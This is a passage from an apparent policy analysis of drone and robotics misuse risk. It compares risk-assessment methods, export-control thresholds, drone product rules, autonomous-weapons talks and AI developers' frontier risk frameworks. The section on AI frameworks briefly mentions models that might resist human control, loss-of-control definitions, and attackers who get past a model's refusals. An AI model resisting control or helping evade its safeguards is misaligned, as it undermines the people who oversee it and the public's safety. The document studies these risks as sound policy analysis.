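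The ratings also changed between versions. In 2010 Tucker rated two technologies, viral genome synthesis and miniature devices for making chemicals, high for both misuse and governability. By 2012 only the chemical devices were high on both, according to Michael Moodie's Arms Control Association review, *Managing the Security Risks of Emerging Technologies*. The governability rating for psychoactive drug development rose from low to at least medium. A change of judgement seems a more likely explanation than any small changes in the technologies over those two years. Moodie wondered whether another group of equally qualified experts would have reached the same conclusions.

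He also objected that Tucker presumed some people would want to misuse each technology. Misuse depends on people as well as on the technology. One historical case in the 2012 book describes how people in government and industry worked deliberately to develop a military nerve agent from a British insecticide. Tucker knew this, and he considered chemical and biological terrorism unlikely because terrorists usually lack the skills and prefer familiar weapons. He left intent out of his assessment because he thought the evidence about motives was too weak to rate.

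### The National Academies framework

The National Academy of Sciences' *Biodefense in the Age of Synthetic Biology* (2018) describes a method that a committee developed for the US Department of Defense. Synthetic biology is the design and construction of biological parts and organisms. The committee considered four factors:

- how usable the technology is, including whether any bottleneck still holds it back
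- how usable the result would be as a weapon
- what an actor would need in expertise, resources and size of organisation
- how well defenders could prevent, recognise, trace or limit an attack

The committee placed each capability on a scale relative to the others, using a wider bar where members were less certain, and then made an overall judgement. It gave no numerical scores or weights because the factors overlap. For example, a tool that is easy to use also demands less expertise, so adding up points would count the same advantage twice. The committee rated re-creating known viruses as a high concern for the usability of the technology but only a medium concern for what an actor would need.

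This suits drones better than Tucker's method in one important respect, because it includes the chance that defenders will prevent an attack. The committee was also less concerned where a plotter would have to ask legitimate researchers for goods or help, since doing so might expose the plot. Rezwan Ferdaus and Skyler Philippi ran a similar risk when they asked strangers for explosives.

However, the result is only a relative ranking, like the one from the London workshop on AI crime. The committee also did not assess real actors' intentions and capabilities, which would probably have required classified information. A threat assessment would have to cover those.

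### Righetti and Boulanin's method for robotics

Righetti and Boulanin adapt standard risk management to open robotics, meaning research, software and designs that anyone can read or download. An assessor first describes what could go wrong, then estimates how likely it is and how much harm it would do.

The likelihood of misuse depends on the research topic, the maturity of the work and the form of its release, which together determine what resources someone would need to obtain, modify and misuse it. Research on swarms offers more opportunities for misuse than research on surgical robots, and mature software takes less work to misuse than a theory. Public, well-documented source code is easier for a stranger to use than an article behind a paywall.

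An assessor judges harm by who or what would suffer, how widespread the damage would be, whether it could happen repeatedly, and whether it would follow directly or through other events. Righetti and Boulanin rate drone flight-control software as riskier than an open-source surgical robot because the software is more likely to be misused directly and can cause harm on a larger scale by making a machine mobile.

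The assessor then gives likelihood and harm a score from 1 to 3 and multiplies them.

| | Low harm (1) | Medium harm (2) | High harm (3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Low likelihood (1)** | 1, low risk | 2, low risk | 3, medium risk |
| **Medium likelihood (2)** | 2, low risk | 4, medium risk | 6, high risk |
| **High likelihood (3)** | 3, medium risk | 6, high risk | 9, high risk |

Developers use the result to choose among four responses. They can accept the risk and release the work as it is, or avoid the risk by pausing or not publishing. They can mitigate it, for example by releasing the work in stages or restricting access, or transfer it, which here means warning colleagues or alerting a government. A warning reduces the risk only if the people who receive it act on it.

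Righetti and Boulanin offer the matrix only as an example, and it has an error that would matter in use. The grid labels a score of 3 as medium risk, but the key puts it in the low band, where a developer may not need to act. The key also puts 6 in both the medium and high bands.

### Scoring a paper and a software package

Two hypothetical examples involve visual navigation, which lets a machine find its way using a camera. One is a researcher's theoretical paper, and the other is a company's mature, documented software package. The scores below are only illustrative.

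| Factor | Theoretical paper | Software package |
|---|---|---|
| Maturity | An idea that nobody has tested on a machine | Working, tested code |
| Form of release | An article for specialists | A public download with instructions |
| Expertise needed to reuse it | High, because someone must write and test the code | Lower, though someone must still fit it to a machine |
| Likelihood of misuse | 1 | 3 |
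| Scale of harm | 2 | 2 |
| Risk score | 2, low | 6, high |

The harm score is the same in both cases because the function is the same. It is 2 instead of 3 because navigation helps a drone reach a place but does not supply a means of causing harm. The overall scores differ only because of maturity, form and expertise. On these scores, the researcher could publish the paper as it is, while the company should look for ways to reduce the risk.

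Two reasonable assessors could still score the package very differently. One might give it 2 for likelihood, because consumer drones already navigate well and an attacker has little need for this program, and 1 for harm, because most recorded drone attacks kill nobody. The score would be 2. Another might give it 3 for both, reasoning that armed groups everywhere could use one free program thousands of times, for a score of 9.

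One assessor is judging the harm from a typical attack and the other the total harm from every misuse, so neither has made a mistake. Righetti and Boulanin's questions about scale and repetition favour using the total, but the matrix doesn't require it. In this example, the assessors' disagreement about one package is larger than the original gap between the package and the paper.

The paper's score is also debatable. AI programming tools make it easier to turn published equations into code, so an assessor might raise the paper's likelihood score from 1 to 2 and its risk score from 2 to 4, which is medium. As coding gets easier, there is less reason to treat publishing an idea differently from publishing a program.

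### Weaknesses in the scores

The scores from 1 to 3 only give an order. A likelihood of 2 is higher than 1 but not necessarily twice as high, so multiplying the scores can misrank risks in the way Tony Cox described. Suppose, with invented numbers, that low, medium and high likelihood mean chances of 1, 5 and 25 percent, and that low, medium and high harm mean 1, 5 and 100 deaths. A risk with medium likelihood and medium harm scores 4 and has an expected toll of 0.25 deaths. A risk with low likelihood and high harm scores only 3 but has an expected toll of one death, so the matrix would rank the smaller danger first. Britain's risk register does publish what its bands mean.

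Components can also look harmless when each is assessed alone. Suppose a group needs three software packages for a capability and can't write any of them, and three developers each release one. If the developers consider only their own work, each can correctly conclude that their package is no use to the group by itself, yet the group ends up with all three. If they also check what is already public, the last to release will seem responsible for the entire increase in risk, although all three packages were equally necessary.

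The National Academy of Sciences committee assessed capabilities instead of individual technologies, because a harmful capability usually takes several technologies. An assessor in robotics could do the same by considering everything a machine needs to travel somewhere without a pilot, then asking what a new package adds. Most developers don't know enough about one another's work to do this. Righetti and Boulanin suggest that a professional body keep records of actual misuse. Such records would show which combinations of technologies matter in practice.

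A group that has every component still has to make them work together, and fitting a guidance kit to Ukrainian drones could take weeks. *The GPT Dilemma* (Hickey, 2024) counts research, hardware, testing and compatibility with existing equipment among the costs of converting civilian AI to military use. An assessment that left out these costs would exaggerate the danger of publishing the components.

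General-purpose AI models for robots may reduce that cost, because one model can perform several functions on different machines. Righetti and Boulanin warn that such models are increasingly ready for misuse. These models could also simplify the assessment, since a single developer would know about the whole combination.

Benefits are even harder to score, and the matrix does not include them. Righetti and Boulanin want assessors to weigh the risk against scientific progress, wider access to innovation, and gains in health and safety. Assessors have no agreed way to compare a faster search for earthquake survivors with a small increase in the chance of an attack. Software companies, academics and people who live near a war may all weigh these differently.

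People may disagree about whether a use is a harm or a benefit. Ukrainian manufacturers put free flight-control software into attack drones, which some assessors would call misuse and others legitimate self-defence. *The Limits of Dual Use*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, raises the same problem with the official US definition of dual use in the life sciences, because a government may be able to justify a supposed misapplication on national security grounds.

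*Why I Believe Open Robotics*, a personal blog post by imstevenpmwork, defends openness by listing technologies whose release people wrongly expected to end in disaster. It also argues that open projects are often more robust because thousands of contributors examine them. This second argument is convincing about faults and security holes but much weaker about deliberate misuse, because software with fewer faults also works better for an attacker.

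Developers often have to judge their own work. Righetti and Boulanin propose self-assessment checklists, but they also want a range of people to take part and journals to have serious assessments reviewed. IEEE Spectrum's *navigating the dual use dilemma*, which presents their proposal to a wider audience, adds that funders could make assessments a condition of support. Outside involvement matters because developers tend to stress a technology's benefits and play down its distant risks, as Tucker observed. They may also lack relevant knowledge outside their field. A roboticist, for example, may know nothing about the supply of explosives.

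Independent reviewers can also have conflicts of interest. Tucker cites the biosecurity scholar Gregory Koblentz, who argued that an American advisory board on risky biological research had such a conflict because the agency that ran it was also responsible for promoting research. A simple safeguard would be to have two outsiders score the work separately and publish both scores with their reasons. If one gave the navigation package a 2 and the other gave it a 9, readers would know not to rely much on either score.

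### Does robotics need rules of its own?

Strict rules govern who may do certain nuclear and biological research, where they may do it and sometimes whether they may publish it. Righetti and Boulanin find no comparable rules for robotics and very little guidance. Engineers have few incentives to assess their software before they release it, and most technical universities don't teach them about dual-use risks. Export controls can apply to robotics, but they weren't written to guide responsible research.

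The UN's disarmament office, UNODA, points out that international talks on AI usually cover either military or civilian systems, but not both. Civilian systems that someone could misuse in a conflict therefore get too little attention in either set of talks.

Biology's rules are an imperfect model. American policy concentrated on dangerous pathogens and on knowledge that someone could directly misapply. *When All Research Is Dual Use*, in Issues in Science and Technology, argues that this focus overlooked other risks, such as those from combining biology with AI. A list of dangerous robot components could likewise miss risks that fall outside it.

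Nuclear rules are an even worse fit. Tucker notes that weapons-grade nuclear material is hard to make, has few civilian uses and gives off detectable radiation. None of this is true of navigation software. In a drone attack, the closest equivalent to nuclear material is probably military explosives, which governments already restrict.

Open Robotics, the organisation behind a widely used software system for robots, made a voluntary pledge in *General Purpose Robots Should Not Be Weaponized* (2022) not to weaponise mobile robots or support others who do. Boston Dynamics and several other manufacturers signed the same open letter. The pledge can guide what the signatories build and sell, but it gives them little control over people who download free software such as Open Robotics' system, which already has a military version. Righetti and Boulanin consider the pledge useful but very narrow.

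One argument for doing more rests partly on the claim that any motivated individual or group can make a mobile weapon from open designs and commercial parts, whereas only a few well-resourced actors can produce nuclear and biological weapons. *The PPOu Framework*, by Goldstein and Sastry, offers a useful way to test such claims, though it was developed for AI. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, summarises it as separating three questions: whether a system can do something at all, how well it does it, and whether anyone is using it that way.

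If the allegations against Joshua Brydon in Maine are true, an individual can make such a weapon. But the failed plots outside war zones provide little evidence that individuals can do it well, and armed groups account for nearly all the known use. The sceptics' points about explosives and organisation help to explain this. Righetti and Boulanin's method doesn't cover explosives or organisation, because it measures only how hard it is to misuse a piece of robotics work. The claim is therefore reasonable for many armed groups and some individuals, but not for "any motivated individual".

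The comparison with nuclear weapons also shows that a single score can hide important differences between risks. On the matrix, a makeshift drone attack with high likelihood and low harm scores 3, and so does a nuclear attack with low likelihood and high harm, although no government would treat the two dangers alike. Some guidance specific to robotics can still be justified without the broader claim, because armed groups already misuse commercial drones and open-source software, and a short assessment before releasing mature flight software would take its developers very little effort.

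## What can export controls, product rules and arms talks do?

An export control list names the goods, software and technical knowledge that a company needs a licence to send abroad. Governments wrote the main lists to keep military advantages from rival states, so most entries start at the level of performance an army would want. The lists are therefore poorly suited to stopping small groups, which can do harm with much less capable equipment. Export controls also have no direct effect on people who buy a drone from a shop in their own country, because the sale involves no export.

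### How the lists set thresholds

Two international agreements cover most of the relevant technology: the Wassenaar Arrangement, for conventional arms and dual-use goods, and the Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR), for rockets and uncrewed aircraft that could deliver weapons of mass destruction. National governments issue the licences under both. Wassenaar's members agree on a common list by consensus, as NTI's *Wassenaar Arrangement* explains, and each government enforces it through its own law.

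The UK government's *UK export control list 2025* (2025) combines entries from both agreements. Most of them turn on something an engineer can measure.

| Item | When it needs a licence | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Drone designed to fly out of its operator's sight | It can fly for an hour, or for 30 minutes if it can also take off and stay stable in gusts of 46 km/h | Wassenaar |
| One class of thermal camera | It takes more than nine images a second, with some exceptions | Wassenaar |
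| Inertial navigation system for aircraft | Its position error grows by no more than 0.8 nautical miles (1.5 km) an hour | Wassenaar |
| Any other drone | It has a range of 300 km | MTCR |

An inertial navigation system estimates its position from its own motion sensors, without satellite signals, so small errors accumulate. The limit of 0.8 nautical miles is a median, so half of the errors would be smaller. Equipment this accurate matters on a long flight, but a small drone that flies for 20 minutes with ordinary satellite positioning does not need it.

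Category I of the Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR) covers complete systems that can carry at least 500 kg for at least 300 km, and members are supposed to refuse nearly all exports of them. Category II includes drones that can fly 300 km with any payload, and members judge those exports case by case. Most commercial drones fly a few kilometres, so the MTCR covers almost none of the drones that cartels and insurgents buy for themselves. It is more relevant to long-range drones like those of the Houthis, but Iran, the Houthis' main supporter, isn't a member.

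### When consumer products catch up

An export-control threshold stays fixed until governments agree to change it, while consumer products keep improving. DJI's first Phantom, in 2013, flew for about 10 to 15 minutes on a charge. In 2021 the company advertised 46 minutes for its Mavic 3. A 30-minute flight time no longer distinguishes specialised aircraft from consumer drones, so only the condition about wind can now keep a drone like the Mavic off the control list. If flight times rise by another third, that condition won't keep such drones off either, because the list covers any drone that can fly out of sight for an hour.

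The entry for video cameras has become dated in a similar way. One of its thresholds for colour cameras is 12 million pixels, but some mobile phones record video at about 33 million pixels per frame. The entry still excludes most consumer cameras, probably because it also requires another feature, such as special mirrors or the ability to record exactly where the camera is pointing. Phones already contain a compass and tilt sensors, so this requirement may stop excluding them too.

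Once ordinary products exceed an export-control threshold, governments usually stop controlling them rather than require licences for goods that millions of people buy. In December 2025, members of the Wassenaar Arrangement removed from their control list some temperature sensors and underwater vision systems that they now thought had no military significance, according to the *Statement Issued by the Plenary Chair on 2025 Outcomes* (2025). They also revised the entries for cameras and imaging sensors.

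The United States did much the same for drones in the summer of 2026. *Hot Drone Summer*, a summary by the law firm Cozen O'Connor, says the new rule adjusts controls on civilian drones that are "no longer sensitive". Another law firm, Wilson Sonsini, says drones with lower endurance now have their own entry with lighter controls. Exporters must still check that no military user is behind a sale involving Burma (Myanmar), Cambodia, China, Iraq, Nicaragua or Venezuela. Drones with more endurance, or with certain cameras, radars or motion sensors, stay under the stricter national security controls.

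These checks are relevant to Myanmar, where the army modifies commercial drones for attacks. But they mainly concern armies and cover only six countries, while armed groups in at least 17 countries used drones in 2025.

Governments can loosen a control without dropping it. In an earlier rule, BIS, the US Commerce Department's export-control office, ended a licence requirement for some thermal cameras going to 36 destinations but required exporters to report the sales twice a year. The British list exempts some thermal cameras built into passenger cars if the camera stops working when removed. That exemption depends on how the product is built rather than how well it performs, so better cameras won't make it obsolete.

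Lists also take time to change. The EU's November 2025 list incorporated MTCR changes from March 2024 and Wassenaar changes from December 2024, according to the *Summary of 2025 amendments to Annex I to Regulation (EU) 2021/821* (2025). Even without counting the original negotiations, those were delays of about 20 and 11 months, in which time a drone company can bring out a new model.

Wassenaar works by consensus, so any of its 42 members, which include Russia, Ukraine and the United States, can block a change. The EU has partly worked around this with its 2025 update, which added items that EU members supported but the international groups could not agree on unanimously, according to the European Studies Unit's *Publication of the updated Annex I to Regulation 2021/821 for 2025*. Small drones don't seem to have been the priority since then. *Check your material master*, a guide by the software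 company AEB to the list that took effect on 20 November 2026, lists chip-making equipment, special materials and turbine technology among the main additions, but no drones or cameras.

Software is even harder to control with a list. The British list covers source code for running inertial navigation equipment, even if the equipment itself is too imprecise to need a licence. But Wassenaar's general rules exempt software in the public domain, so free flight-control programs are largely outside the system, and their developers decide whether to release them.

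### Catch-all clauses

A catch-all clause lets a government control an unlisted product based on who will use it or for what purpose. Article 4 of the EU's dual-use regulation requires a licence for any dual-use item if the authorities tell the exporter that it may be meant for weapons of mass destruction, or for military use in a country under an arms embargo. An exporter who already knows of such a purpose must tell the authorities. Article 4 doesn't mention terrorism, but Article 9 lets individual member states restrict unlisted items for public security, including to prevent terrorist acts.

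China belongs to neither Wassenaar nor the MTCR, but its controls may matter more for small drones than any other country's, since the Chinese company DJI makes most consumer drones. China began requiring export licences for some higher-performance drones and parts, including certain engines and infrared cameras, in September 2023. A revision a year later ended temporary controls on some consumer models and banned the export of any civilian drone not on its control list for military purposes, terrorism or weapons of mass destruction.

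Chinese and American policy have both moved towards licensing the most capable drones and checking the purpose of the rest. This is sensible because falling prices make performance thresholds obsolete, but not catch-all clauses, which control exports according to their intended use. A catch-all clause only works, however, if somebody knows or suspects what the buyer intends. An exporter should worry about an order for 500 drones from an unknown trader near a war zone, but can infer almost nothing from an order for one drone from a private address.

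### Rules for the product

Product rules also apply to domestic sales, so they are more relevant to lone actors. Most of them exist for aviation safety. In the EU's lightest class, a drone must weigh less than 250 g, fly no faster than 19 metres a second (68 km/h) and climb no higher than 120 metres above its take-off point, according to EASA's *Annex to Delegated Regulation (EU) 2019/945*. The manufacturer builds these limits in, so they reduce the damage a careless pilot can do.

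With remote identification, a drone broadcasts its position and an identifying code, like a number plate, while it flies. The US requires this of most drones that must be registered, and the EU requires it of most heavier classes. During an event such as the World Cup, police could use the signal to find a fan whose drone has strayed into restricted airspace and ask them to land it, which would leave police more time to deal with drones they can't account for.

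Geofencing is software that uses a drone's position to keep it out of restricted areas. For years, DJI's drones would not take off in some of these areas. Paterson and Khalil report that in November 2025 the company announced it would end these restrictions worldwide and warn pilots instead. They think the change shows a basic limit of rules that depend on a manufacturer's cooperation.

They also overstate the law when they write that European, British, American and Japanese rules all mandate geofencing. The American remote identification rule requires a drone to broadcast identifying information but does not bar it from any area. The EU rule requires many drones to warn the pilot about restricted airspace, but not to block the flight. DJI's old system therefore went further than the law in its largest Western markets, and the company was free to withdraw it. If governments want drones to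 block such flights automatically, they will have to require it. They would also have to decide how a fire brigade or a licensed surveyor gets permission to fly in restricted airspace.

In December 2025 the US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) added DJI to its "covered list" of equipment that it considers a security risk, which keeps new DJI models off the American market. The decision also covered new models from other foreign makers, and the FCC later allowed some exceptions. The decision did not ban drones that people already owned or models the FCC had already approved. Paterson and Khalil warn that the restrictions could hurt police and emergency services that depend on DJI.

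The restriction is poorly suited to preventing small-group attacks because it selects drones by where they come from, regardless of what the buyer intends. It may still reverse some of the fall in prices for American buyers. That won't be much of a test of whether price affects the number of attacks, because the United States had so few drone attacks before the restriction.

All of these product rules are a weak barrier against a determined attacker, because they depend on compliance and someone planning a murder has already decided to break a more serious law. They can still help the police by making ordinary flights easier to recognise.

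### The talks in Geneva

Diplomats have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty whose protocols restrict particular weapons, such as landmines and blinding lasers. In 2019 its members endorsed 11 guiding principles. Under one of them, states that develop or acquire new autonomous weapons should consider the risk that terrorist groups will obtain them, along with physical security and protection against hacking.

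This principle isn't binding, and it concerns what governments do with their own weapons. But it still matters for small groups, because they may be able to capture or buy military guidance products that they couldn't build. The encryption and mission codes on some Ukrainian guidance systems are the kind of safeguard the principle calls for, although their makers were more worried about Russia than about terrorists.

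Talks on binding rules for autonomous weapons have gone badly. An expert group finished three years of work in September 2026 with a report that Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) calls significantly watered down. The convention's members met in November for a review conference, where many wanted to start negotiating a treaty. By the middle of the conference, 98 states supported a binding agreement, according to Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*.

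Decisions under the convention need consensus, so those 98 could not outvote the others. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, describes how the text was weakened over the final days. A proposal to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028 became one for a "framework protocol", and then one for an instrument with both binding and non-binding elements. Russia reportedly objected to the words "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions", and both were cut from the draft in the early hours of 21 November. The members agreed only to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument", without settling its content or legal status.

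Løvold works with Lex International, which favours a treaty. In his headline he blames both Russia and the United States, but he attributes the decisive refusals on the last night to Russia alone. The case against the United States is that it had helped weaken earlier drafts, in September and again during the conference. Either country can block a binding text later, so a treaty through this route looks unlikely for some years. Supporters could negotiate one elsewhere without the two countries, but it would not bind either of them.

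Even the strongest of these proposals would have had little effect on most drone attacks by armed groups. The talks concern weapons that select and attack targets without human intervention, but people steer most of the drones that insurgents and cartels use. A treaty might help later by limiting how many fully autonomous weapons armies build, and therefore how many they can lose or give away. It would do less to stop people from adapting civilian software for attacks.

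The UN's counter-terrorism work addresses the problem more directly. In 2017 the Security Council adopted resolution 2370, on keeping weapons away from terrorists, which condemns the flow of drones and their components to Islamic State and al-Qaeda. In 2023 the Council's counter-terrorism committee adopted the non-binding Abu Dhabi Guiding Principles on terrorists' use of drones, which encourage governments to assess the threat, regulate drones and work with industry while respecting human rights. The principles may be most useful to governments that want to write their first drone rules, but those governments also tend to have the fewest inspectors and police officers to enforce them.

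### Whom do controls burden?

The case for controls is strongest against groups that need many drones. Suppose, with invented numbers, that every purchase has an independent 2 percent chance of alerting a seller or a customs officer. The chance of at least one alert in $n$ purchases is

$$1 - 0.98^{n}.$$

That chance is 2 percent for someone who buys one drone, 64 percent for a group that makes 50 purchases, and 98 percent for a group that makes 200. A control that hardly affects a lone actor could therefore still limit an armed group's campaign.

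Real purchases are not independent, and one friendly trader may supply a whole group. After an alert, an insurgency may lose a shipment and carry on, while a lone actor whom the police identify will probably be stopped. A group with a state sponsor can avoid the market altogether. Still, controls on bulk sales fit the evidence from the Sahel, where Lyammouri and Milnes judged that lack of equipment now limits armed groups more than lack of ability.

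Controls may also raise prices. The increase in drone costs that ACLED reported in Myanmar has happened since 2023, when China's controls began, but the army's disruption of supplies could also explain it. So drones can become more expensive in a war zone while consumer models get cheaper elsewhere.

Even a control that some buyers evade may delay a group by a year or two. How much the delay helps depends on what defenders do in the meantime. It would be useful in the United States, where counter-drone training for local police has been slow to expand. Traceability also helps, because investigators who recover a drone can use sales records to find out where it left the legal market and warn the supplier.

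But nearly everyone who buys a drone is harmless. Suppose ten of a million buyers are planning an attack, and a background check flags 80 percent of those ten but wrongly flags 1 percent of the others. It would flag eight attackers and about 10,000 innocent people, or one attacker for every 1,250 false alarms. Investigating them all would take a lot of police time, and the two attackers the check missed would still get their drones. Farmers, film crews and rescue teams would bear the delays and costs.

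Licences for individual consumer drones therefore seem likely to burden civilians more than the security benefit would justify. Checks on bulk orders and military guidance products would affect far fewer civilians and focus on the groups that already carry out most of the attacks. For lone actors, controls on explosives are likely to do more than controls on drones. EU law already requires sellers to report suspicious purchases of certain chemicals that can be used to make explosives. Far fewer people have an innocent reason to buy large amounts of those chemicals than to buy a drone, so a report is more likely to lead the police to someone dangerous.

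## How do AI developers' risk frameworks treat conventional weapons?

Export controls and product rules apply to particular goods, but someone who wants to make a drone fly itself can also ask a general-purpose AI model for help. The companies that train the most capable models publish frameworks that set out which dangers they test for and what they will do if a model proves dangerous. Anthropic and OpenAI, two of the leading developers, use these frameworks to address the risk that a model will help someone with chemical or biological weapons, but they deal with drones and conventional explosives mainly through their rules for customers.

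### How a capability threshold works

A capability threshold is a level of ability at which a developer considers a model dangerous enough to need stronger safeguards. The developer names a harm, works out how a model could contribute to it, and tests whether the model makes it easier for people to cause. If the model crosses the threshold, the developer adds safeguards, such as training it to refuse certain requests or monitoring its use.

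OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets the "High" threshold for biological and chemical weapons at meaningful help for a novice, meaning anyone with a basic technical background in the subject. The help must exceed what tools available in 2021 could provide. Using a fixed date captures the combined effect of successive models. If OpenAI compared each model only with the one before, five models in a row could each make an attacker 10 percent more likely to succeed without causing much concern, although together they would raise the chance by 61 percent ($1.1^5 = 1.61$).

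Before releasing a model, OpenAI runs automated tests that roughly indicate whether the model has reached a threshold. If the results are unclear, it may commission slower work, such as laboratory studies or reviews by outside experts. It tests versions of the model that almost never refuse, to find out what a determined attacker could get from it. OpenAI still treats the result as a minimum, because people may later find ways to get more out of the model.

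A panel of OpenAI leaders reviews the evidence and recommends what to do. A model above the "High" threshold needs adequate safeguards before release, and one above the "Critical" threshold needs them during development as well. OpenAI's leadership can reject the panel's advice, but a board committee oversees the leadership's decisions.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) also uses thresholds but separates the company's own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic won't commit to following those recommendations unless other developers do too. It argues that if one careful developer paused while others carried on, the least careful would set the pace of AI development.

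### Which harms have a threshold

OpenAI's 2025 framework has three main categories: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that speeds up AI research. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote to comply with Californian and EU rules, covers cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, loss of control over a model, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. The EU's 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI lists the same four risks. Developers following the code should also look for other large-scale risks, including risks to public safety, so they could choose to add conventional weapons.

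Google DeepMind (2025) says its framework addresses risks in proportion to their severity. The September 2025 version set thresholds for CBRN weapons, cyberattacks, manipulation and automated AI research, and also covered models that might resist human control. In April 2026 the company added "tracked capability levels" in some domains.

| Framework | Weapons with a threshold or named as a risk | Drones and conventional explosives |
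|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, *Preparedness Framework* | Biological and chemical | No category |
| OpenAI, *Frontier Governance Framework* | CBRN | No category |
| Anthropic, July 2026 | Chemical and biological | No threshold of their own |
| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | CBRN | No threshold |
| EU code of practice, 2025 | CBRN | Not among the named risks |

The 2026 International AI Safety Report, written by a large group of experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, has similar priorities. Its chapters on malicious use cover criminal uses of AI-generated content, manipulation, cyberattacks, and biological and chemical weapons.

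Anthropic comes closest to including conventional weapons. One of its thresholds covers AI that could automate or dramatically speed up the work of large, top-tier research teams, and its examples of sensitive fields include robotics and weapons development. For now, Anthropic tests only for automated AI research under this threshold, because it considers that easier to assess. The threshold concerns shifts in the global balance of power, so a model that could replace a missile laboratory might eventually cross it, but one that helped a single person reprogram a hobby drone would not.

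Nuclear weapons have also become less prominent in these frameworks. In 2025 OpenAI moved nuclear and radiological risks to a list of subjects for further research, partly because it could not study them fully without classified information. Anthropic added a chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) threshold in March 2025, according to its log of policy changes (2026), but its July 2026 policy names only chemical and biological weapons. The absence of drones therefore doesn't show that developers consider them harmless.

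Usage policies fill part of the gap. OpenAI's policy explicitly bans help with developing conventional weapons, and Anthropic's covers weapons and explosives generally. OpenAI also trains its models to refuse high-risk requests about building weapons, and tests whether they do. But refusal tests only measure how often a model declines to help. Without an uplift test for explosives, a developer won't know how much its model would help someone who got past the refusals.

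### Why conventional weapons fall below the top tier

OpenAI puts a danger on its main list only if it meets five criteria. There must be a plausible route to the harm and a way to measure the relevant ability. The harm must be severe, which OpenAI defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It must also be "net new", meaning people could not already cause it with older tools, and either immediate or impossible to remedy.

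Help with drone autonomy would probably meet the measurability criterion, since a researcher can count how often a simulated drone completes a harmless route. It would almost certainly fail the severity criterion, because at the Mexican rate of 0.35 deaths per incident, it would take about 5,700 incidents to kill 2,000 people.

Whether AI-assisted drone attacks count as a "net new" harm under OpenAI's framework depends on the attacker. Islamic State was carrying out dozens of armed drone attacks a month in 2017, so AI would not give a large armed group a wholly new ability. But OpenAI also counts a harm as new if older tools would not have let "that threat actor" cause it. If AI let an individual do what once took an organisation, the harm would meet this criterion but still fail the one on severity.

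The *Frontier Governance Framework* sets a much lower bar, which includes risks that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths in a single incident. Conventional weapons can kill that many people, as the 51 deaths in the Christchurch shootings show. The framework still leaves them out because they are not among the four kinds of risk it chose to apply the bar to. The height of the bar is therefore not the only reason that conventional weapons are missing.

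OpenAI's definition of loss of control is a partial exception, because it includes conduct by a model acting on its own that would be murder or assault if a person did it. The definition might cover a model that chose and attacked somebody without instructions, but it would not cover a model that helped a person carry out the same attack.

Developers still have good reason to concentrate on the worst dangers. Testing requires scarce experts, and covering every possible weapon would leave them less time for those that could kill thousands. Safeguards would also be harder to limit to harmful requests. Hickey, who wrote about general-purpose models while at OpenAI, argues that civilian and military uses are difficult to tell apart at every stage of development. A farmer and an attacker could ask for the same help with navigation software, whereas far fewer people have an innocent reason to ask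 how to make a nerve agent.

### Can many small attacks add up?

One reason OpenAI gives for its "High" threshold in cybersecurity is that a model could greatly increase the volume of existing kinds of attack. OpenAI could apply the same reasoning to drones. The comparison is imperfect, because an attacker can copy a malicious program almost for free, but every drone attack needs another aircraft and usually more explosives.

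Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang (2026), in *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk*, use a simple model of the expected harm from catastrophic terrorism:

$$\text{expected harm} = \text{attempts} \times \text{success rate} \times \text{severity}.$$

They judge that AI help with planning will probably increase the number of attempts and the success rate. They are less sure about severity, because planning help doesn't remove the physical obstacles to an attack. They don't estimate how large any of these changes would be.

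In the model, modest increases can multiply. Suppose, with invented numbers, that there are ten attempted drone attacks a year, one in ten succeeds, and each success kills three people, giving three expected deaths a year. If AI raises both the number of attempts and the success rate by half, expected deaths rise to 6.75, even though each successful attack still kills three people.

Suppose that a biological attack would kill 100,000 people and has a one in 10,000 chance of happening each year, which is ten expected deaths a year. If AI raises that chance by half, it adds five expected deaths a year, more than the 3.75 it adds through drones. But if the starting chance is one in 100,000, AI adds only 0.5. The choice of which danger deserves more attention therefore depends on a probability that nobody can measure well. Developers can also reasonably give extra weight to a disaster from which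 a society might not recover.

Lone actors may gain the most from AI relative to what they can do now, because an insurgency may already have engineers and experienced pilots. But armed groups could still account for more of the extra harm. If AI doubled successful attacks by lone actors from two to four a year and raised an armed group's from 200 to 220, the armed group would account for 20 of the 22 additional attacks. A framework concerned with small attacks would have to consider both, but current frameworks' thresholds for novices would cover only lone actors.

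### Marginal risk, step by step

When AI companies refer to "marginal risk", they are often comparing themselves with their competitors. If another developer releases a dangerous model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may relax its own, provided it says so publicly, doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk, and stays more protective than the competitor. Anthropic requires approval from its board and an independent trust if such a comparison plays a major role in a decision to go ahead. Without these conditions, any developer could justify its own model by pointing to a competitor's.

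In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024), Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues compare a model with everything people could already use, including search engines and older software. They developed their method for open models, which anyone can download and run. It has six steps, and applying them to general help with drone autonomy would look roughly like this:

1. **Identify the threat.** A lone actor asks a model for help in making a drone navigate by itself, intending to use it in an attack.
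2. **Estimate the risk without the model.** Consumer drones already steady themselves and follow routes, and flight-control software is free. Paterson and Khalil also list open-source design files among the things that already lower the barrier. Kempkey and colleagues cite a count in which cartel drone attacks in Mexico rose from 5 in 2020 to 233 in 2022, before chatbots were in wide use.
3. **Consider existing defences.** Police investigations and controls on explosives work much the same way whether a plotter learned from a chatbot, a manual or a friend.
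4. **Look for evidence of added risk.** A model could save the plotter time on writing and correcting code. The evidence should show how much more the plotter achieves than with ordinary tools, not merely that the model gives a relevant answer.
5. **Ask how easily society can defend against the added risk.** The company behind a closed model, which people can use only through its own service, can block a suspicious customer. Nobody can do that once someone has downloaded an open model, so the defence must come from police work, explosives controls and protection at the site.
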